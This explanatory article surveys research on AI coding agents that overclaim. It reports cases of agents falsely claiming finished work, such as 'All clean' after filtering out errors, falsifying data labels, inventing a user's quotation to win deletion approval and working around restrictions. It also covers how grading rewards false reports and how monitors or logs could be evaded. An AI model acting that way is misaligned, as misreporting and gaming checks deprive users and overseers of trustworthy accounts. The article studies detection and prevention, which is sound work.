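These ratios show progress but don't measure how often users should expect a false report. OpenAI also had both models redo 54,218 coding tasks from its staff in a simulation, and a monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of minor misbehaviour, but the figures cover other kinds too. Calling it minor is also debatable, since a false claim to have checked a payments service could be expensive.

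Progress has not been steady. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved far more than GPT-5.5, including by lying to users, though such cases remained rare.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors. It also describes an agent that needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

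A model that reports its work honestly in one test may not do so in another. Digital Applied (2026), describing an earlier Anthropic system card, reports a test in which models summarised coding sessions with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, and Fable 5 only 4.6%. Yet in OverclaimBench, 75.5% of Fable 5's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. A failing test leaves an error message for the model to mention, but nothing in an agent's text marks a file it never opened. Training models to report failing tests may therefore do little to make them disclose files they didn't read.

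OverclaimBench did not include Astra or Fable 5.1, so its rates may be too high for these newer models.

### False report, honest mistake or deception?

An agent's report is false if it doesn't match what the agent did. A false report is an honest mistake if the agent based it on wrong or missing information, and deceptive if the agent had the correct information and made the false statement to mislead.

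The trace can show that a report is false, which is all Smyth and colleagues and Yang and colleagues set out to do. Some of their cases look like mistakes. In one session, an agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to a line stating that the check had run, discarding the lines that would have shown any errors, and then reported "All clean".

The agent that opened one proof and claimed 240 is harder to excuse, because its own text recorded what it had opened. But as with information found by probes, the presence of that record doesn't prove that the model used it. The model may have generated the sentence that usually ends such a report without using the record, which would be careless but not deception in the ordinary sense.

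An agent's later admission of error isn't conclusive either, because it is another self-explanation and models often back down when a user challenges them. Yang and colleagues therefore checked each admitted error against the records.

Evidence of intent has to come from the model's reasoning, its internal activity or how its behaviour changes with the circumstances. Anthropic reports finding signs of "knowing fabrication" in the new model's internals, as it did in earlier models. These interpretations need testing, like any other interpretation of activations.

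An Apollo Research experiment, included in OpenAI's system card, comes closer to testing whether a model intends to deceive. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, although about 34 would have been expected at the original rate. The false labels therefore depended on what seemed to be at stake, unlike random slips. But the explanation could also have made the model work more carefully, so the result doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

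A false "Done" is equally harmful in all three cases to a user deciding whether to accept the work. The distinction matters more to developers, because better record-keeping could prevent many honest mistakes but wouldn't stop a model that has learned to mislead.

### Why would agents overclaim?

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the grader scoring an agent's attempts during reinforcement learning gives 1 point to a report that looks complete and 0.6 to one that admits a gap. If it checks a share q of the reports against the trace and gives 0 to any false claim it catches, an incomplete job earns on average

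1 − q with a false claim of completeness, and 0.6 with an honest report

so the false claim pays unless the grader checks more than 40% of reports. On long tasks, doing all of the work is expensive, while claiming to have done it costs almost nothing.

The same behaviour could arise without any reward for false reports. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always finished them, it would not have learned the difference between finishing the work and saying it had. That difference would appear only on longer tasks.

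Some evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after this change but still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not carry over to admitting that a possible task is unfinished. The stronger models in the Claude and GPT families disclosed gaps no more reliably than the weaker ones.

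Smyth and colleagues did not test whether rewards cause overclaiming. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on the same tasks. Graders would see only the final report for some copies and the full trace for others. The researchers could then compare how often each copy overclaims.

Penalising only false claims could also backfire, because an agent can avoid them by reporting less, as Grok-4.6 often did. Yang and colleagues propose giving graders three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The graders should give the work the same score each time, but give full marks for reporting only to the accurate report.

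## How can an agent's account be checked against what it did?

A grader can reward accurate reports only if it can tell them from overstated ones, and a user reading a single report needs to make the same distinction. A report can mix true and false claims, so the grader and the user both have to check each claim against the execution trace.

### One report, claim by claim

Take a made-up case. A website logs people out after five minutes. A programmer asks an agent to fix this and add the fix to an open pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting approval. The agent reports: "I raised the limit to 30 minutes. All tests pass. The fix is on your pull request, so users will stay logged in." The trace has six entries:

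1. The agent looks up the pull request, which takes its changes from a branch (a separate copy of the code) called "timeout".
2. It lists the project's 310 tests.
3. It changes the limit from 5 minutes to 30.
4. It runs the 42 login tests, and all of them pass.
5. It edits the login code to tidy it up.
6. It sends both changes to a new branch called "login-fix".

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Right version and scope? | Mark |
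|---|---|---|---|
| The agent raised the limit to 30 minutes | The edit to the limit | Yes, entry 3, and no later entry undoes it | Supported |
| All tests pass | A run of all 310 tests after the last edit | No, entry 4 covers 42 tests and comes before the edit in entry 5 | Unsupported |
| The fix is on the pull request | A transfer to "timeout" | No, entry 6 names a different branch | Contradicted |
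| Users will stay logged in | A session that lasts longer than five minutes | No entry tests this | Unsupported |

"All tests pass" may still be true. The mark means only that the trace doesn't establish the claim. A failing test on the final version would change the mark to "contradicted". The programmer can check the claim by running all 310 tests, if nobody has changed the code since the report.

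Some claims need a fourth mark, "unresolved", because the record is missing evidence that may have existed. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 claims that users had disputed unresolved for this reason.

An accurate report would still include the real progress: "The limit is now 30 minutes. The 42 login tests passed before my last edit, and I haven't run the other 268. The change is on login-fix but isn't in your pull request yet."

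### Automating the check

In November 2026 Yang and colleagues published FaithDetector, which automates this kind of check using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model receives a report, the trace leading up to it, and guidance based on errors the researchers had found in other reports. It identifies the checkable claims and gives a verdict on each, with evidence and a reason.

The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 coding reports. One researcher had labelled the claims by hand, and another had verified the labels. For comparison, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and traces and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

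They scored both with macro-F1. For one class of claims, such as the unfaithful ones, precision is the share of a detector's picks that are correct, and recall is the share of the class that it finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, so its macro-F1 was 93.06%. Accuracy would be misleading here because most of the claims were faithful. A detector that labeled every claim faithful would be 79% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

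The published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Same model, simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error, but the simple request did not. FaithDetector also flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because no later entry confirmed that the file existed. The researchers had accepted the claim, since the command normally creates that file. A stricter checker catches more errors but also flags claims that a programmer would reasonably accept without proof.

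FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. The test also left out unresolved claims, which are probably the hardest to judge. The researchers who labelled the claims had designed the detector's categories, so the labels and the detector may share errors. Because the comparison method used only a one-sentence request, the 13-point gap doesn't show how much the categories helped.

### Explaining a whole run

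A user may also want to know how a run unfolded, including parts that the agent's report doesn't mention. The method in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, published in September 2026, starts from the user's request and splits it into separate requirements. At each step of the trace, it answers three yes-or-no questions about each requirement:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
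- Does the agent's own text or tool input support that?
- Does a tool's result support it?

A language model proposes the answers, and every "yes" must cite a specific trace entry. Ordinary code rejects citations to entries that don't exist or are of the wrong kind. The three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, each with its own label. If the agent treats a requirement as settled with no evidence, the label is "ungrounded". If a tool's result settles a requirement but the agent continues as though it were open, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model then turns the table of results into a short narrative and may use only what is in the table.

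The researchers applied the method to 548 traces from three question-answering agents. For 32 of these, a person built a reference table by hand. The method reproduced 81.6% of the reference on average, compared with 6.1% when the same model filled in the whole table in one go. A single wrong detail made an item count as an error, so a score of 6.1% doesn't mean that the rest was invented. The model was also small, and a stronger one might need less help.

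The method did worst, at 64.4%, on a set of traces that mostly recorded the agent's reasoning and no explicit tool calls. It accepts a requirement as grounded even when only the agent's own text supports it. The table labels such cases "self grounded", but a reader of the short narrative might not notice that no tool result supported them. The method also doesn't check whether the final answer is correct.

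### What a trace leaves out

In the login example, the trace shows that the agent ran 42 tests, but not why it ran only those. The model may have judged the other tests irrelevant, or followed a note from an earlier session. It may also have considered a full run and dropped the idea. A chain of thought may give a reason, but that reason must be checked separately.

A trace also lacks anything the tools didn't record. In the "All clean" case from Yang and colleagues, the agent's command kept any error messages out of the trace, and a later check found a formatting error. The trace can also miss events outside the agent's tools. For example, a colleague may change the branch, or a server may keep running the old version. To confirm that a fix is on a pull request or a live website, someone has to look there as well as in the trace.

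### Reading the agent's internal activity

An agent's activations might give information about its next action while a user or deployer can still step in. Tatsat and Shater (2026) tested this at the bank Barclays in *Beyond the Black Box*, using two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each step, they averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens and used a sparse autoencoder to split the average into components. One probe then estimated whether the step required a tool, and another estimated whether the next tool call carried low, medium or high risk. Looking something up was usually low-risk, while sending messages or logging in to an account was high-risk.

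| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whether the step needs a tool | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy on risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low risk" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| High-risk calls identified | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |

The risk figures are only slightly better than those of a rule that rates every call low-risk. The probes found about 70% of the high-risk calls, all of which that rule would miss. But they rated 17 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 21 for Gemma as low-risk, so a deployer couldn't rely on the probes alone to decide which calls need approval.

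The tool-need probe may be more useful for catching omissions. When Tatsat and Shater replayed recorded tasks, GPT-OSS skipped a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those steps. In the login example, a high probe score just before the closing message might have prompted a full test run.

These readings explain little about why the agent acted. The components that mattered most to the tool-need probe had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe the text more than a decision. Removing ten components changed the GPT-OSS probe's output in 4 of 10 cases, but this tested the probe's reliance on them, not the agent's. Probes that read the activations directly were more accurate on the same kind of data, but Tatsat and Shater kept the components because an auditor can inspect them.

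In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for false reports of completion. They gave three small open-weight models tasks that were impossible by design, for example because the tool for reading documents was broken or the file to download didn't exist. They also included similar tasks that the agents could complete. A report counted as false if it claimed or strongly implied success on an impossible task without disclosing the problem.

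The probe combines activations from the first step, a few recent steps and the current one. The first step carries information about what the user asked for, and the later ones about how the work went. The probe's F1 for false reports was about 0.79 for all three models. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a false report above an honest one, was between 0.91 and 0.93. The best results from AI judges that read the text were an F1 of 0.77 and an AUROC of 0.84. Even before the agent had written its report, the probe gave higher scores on average to runs that ended in a false one.

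This result is weaker than it looks, because every false report came from an impossible task and most honest reports came from solvable ones. A detector that only identified impossible tasks, and flagged every report on them, would reach an F1 of about 0.69 and an AUROC of about 0.82 on the full data without detecting dishonesty. The probe did better than that, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

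Xu and colleagues also used the probe to correct agents as they worked. When the score passed 0.5, they instructed the agent to review what it had obtained and disclose any failure. The agent did a similar review if its final report scored high.

| Model | Standing instruction | False reports without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| | No special instruction | 57.9% | 19.3% |
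| | Report limits honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| | No special instruction | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| | Report limits honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average rate fell 40.6 percentage points, from about 57% to 16%. Asking for honesty took fewer resources and alone achieved much of the improvement, particularly for Qwen. The correction experiment used only impossible tasks, so it didn't measure how often the reviews would lead an agent to withdraw a true claim. That could happen often, since about a quarter of the probe's alarms in the detection test were false.

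The method sometimes failed completely. A model had to find the final ingredient in a presentation that contained only random text. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe put the risk of a false report at 0.04%. In another run, the probe raised repeated alarms, but the agent still reported that it had finished a research note and didn't disclose that it had used a substitute source.

Probes can also fail on unfamiliar tasks. On web research tasks left out of its training, the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing. A few labelled examples of these tasks for each instruction and type of outcome raised the AUROC to 0.842. Each model also needs its own probe, and only the provider can run one on a closed model.

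### Explaining the whole system

Even a perfect reading of the model might miss the cause of an agent's mistake. Suppose the agent ran only the login tests because its memory contained the note "skip the full test run, it is slow". The model followed the note, so the mistake began with whatever stored the note or failed to remove it later.

In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that, because of such dependencies, explanations must cover the whole system: the model, its tools, its memory and any other agents. They point out that a misreading at one step can restrict the reasoning two steps later, affect the choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. An explanation of the seventh step alone would miss the original misreading.

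They also argue that explanations of separate parts can't be combined into an explanation of the whole. A list of influential words, a map of influential pixels and a log of commands use different units, and none shows how one part affected another. Standard methods for dividing credit among inputs remove inputs in different combinations and measure how much performance drops. But removing an agent's ability to read the request makes everything after it fail, so the drop is a poor measure of how much each part contributed.

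This objection doesn't rule out smaller changes. An engineer can rerun the task many times with and without the note in memory and compare how often the agent runs all the tests. But the experiment requires a record of what was in memory, what the agent retrieved from it and what other agents sent. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or messages between agents.

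Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test a system-level method. It also applies more strongly to explaining why an agent did something than to reporting what it did. Someone can see that the agent sent the fix to the wrong branch without understanding the whole system, but preventing the same mistake from happening again may require that understanding.

### Labelling the evidence

An account of a whole system mixes several kinds of evidence, and on a screen they can all look equally authoritative. Conklin and North proposed in November 2026 that interfaces label each kind and state when one is missing. For "all tests pass", the display might read:

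| Kind of evidence | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| The agent's statement | "All tests pass." |
| Tool record | 42 of 310 tests passed, before the last edit |
| Internal reading | Not available from this provider |
| Second model's check | Claim goes beyond the tool record |

The labels matter because each one supports a different conclusion. A tool record is evidence that an action took place, but not that the agent drew the right conclusion from it. An internal reading describes a selected state of the model and doesn't confirm that the work succeeded. An explicit "not available" prevents a user from taking missing information as a sign that all is well.

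Conklin and North would also mark places where the kinds of evidence disagree, so that users know where to look. Agreement deserves less weight, because related models may share training data and make the same mistakes. Their prototype can display reasoning and let users navigate it, but it doesn't yet include readings of internal activity. Nobody has shown that such labels improve users' decisions.

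### Who keeps the record, and who reads it?

Whoever runs the agent's tools, whether the user, the deployer or the provider, usually holds the trace. If the work goes wrong, the organisation holding the trace may also be the one facing a complaint, so users need their own copy or an independent party needs access. Voluntary records also have gaps. In the public logs that Yang and colleagues studied, abandoned work may have left no record.

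An agent that can edit files on a computer may be able to edit a log stored there. The harness should therefore write the log somewhere the agent's tools can't reach. It can also give each entry a fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

where H is a function that turns its input into a short code, and any change to the input almost certainly changes the code. Altering an old entry would then change every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outsider has to keep a copy of the latest one. This protects entries that exist but can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

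Complete logs also create a privacy problem, since they contain whatever the agent opened, including customer records and passwords. Before releasing the dataset that Yang and colleagues used, its creators ran software to remove personal information and passwords. But removal can destroy evidence. If a log no longer includes an email address, for example, nobody can use it to check that the agent wrote to the right customer. It would be better to show most readers only the entry that a claim depends on and let a trusted examiner see the rest.

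Few people would read a full log. Some inputs in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* exceeded 250,000 tokens, including the instructions to the model, which would take more than 12 hours to read at about three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. By contrast, the reports in the FaithDetector test averaged about six claims that the researchers could settle. Yang and colleagues advise concentrating on the claims that determine what someone will accept, deploy or build on.

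Software can find the entries behind those claims, but if that software is a language model, it may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. It may also rate explanations too highly. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, people gave a positive overall rating to only 22% of the explanations that a model had written directly from the trace, while an AI judge did so for 83%. The judge was much better at spotting unfaithful explanations when it could compare them with the structured table from the paper's method, flagging 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the trace.

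This suggests using a language model for as little of the checking as possible. Ordinary code can count tests, compare versions and confirm which branch received a change. A language model can split the report into claims and match them to log entries, as long as it quotes each entry so that a person can check the match. The deployer can measure the checker's error rate by planting false claims and having people review a sample of its verdicts. If a developer trains agents against the checker, the deployer needs to repeat the measurement, because the agents may learn to produce reports that get past it.

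### Before, during and after a task

| When | What the user could see | In the login example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The agent's plan and what will count as finished | All 310 tests on the final version, and the fix on "timeout" | The agent may not follow the plan |
| During | A short list of actions and failures, with a pause before serious ones | A request for approval before sending code to "login-fix" | Stopping the agent doesn't undo earlier actions |
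| After | Each claim with its mark and a link to the evidence | "42 of 310 tests passed, before the last edit" | Only covers what the system recorded |

The plan and the list of actions come from Conklin and North's design ideas. Agreeing in advance on what counts as finished also makes the later check easier, because the user and the agent will mean the same thing by "all tests". During the work, most users need to see only departures from the plan and actions that are hard to reverse. Pausing at every step would cancel the benefit of delegating.

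After the task, the agent should list the remaining checks separately. Yang and colleagues also recommend this for the notes that agents leave for later sessions. Otherwise, an agent that resumes the job may treat "all tests pass" as established and build on it without anyone checking the claim again.

Researchers have yet to test these displays on people. An experiment could give people reports that contain known false claims, with and without the marks and links, and measure whether they rely on the true claims and not the false ones, and how long they take to check.
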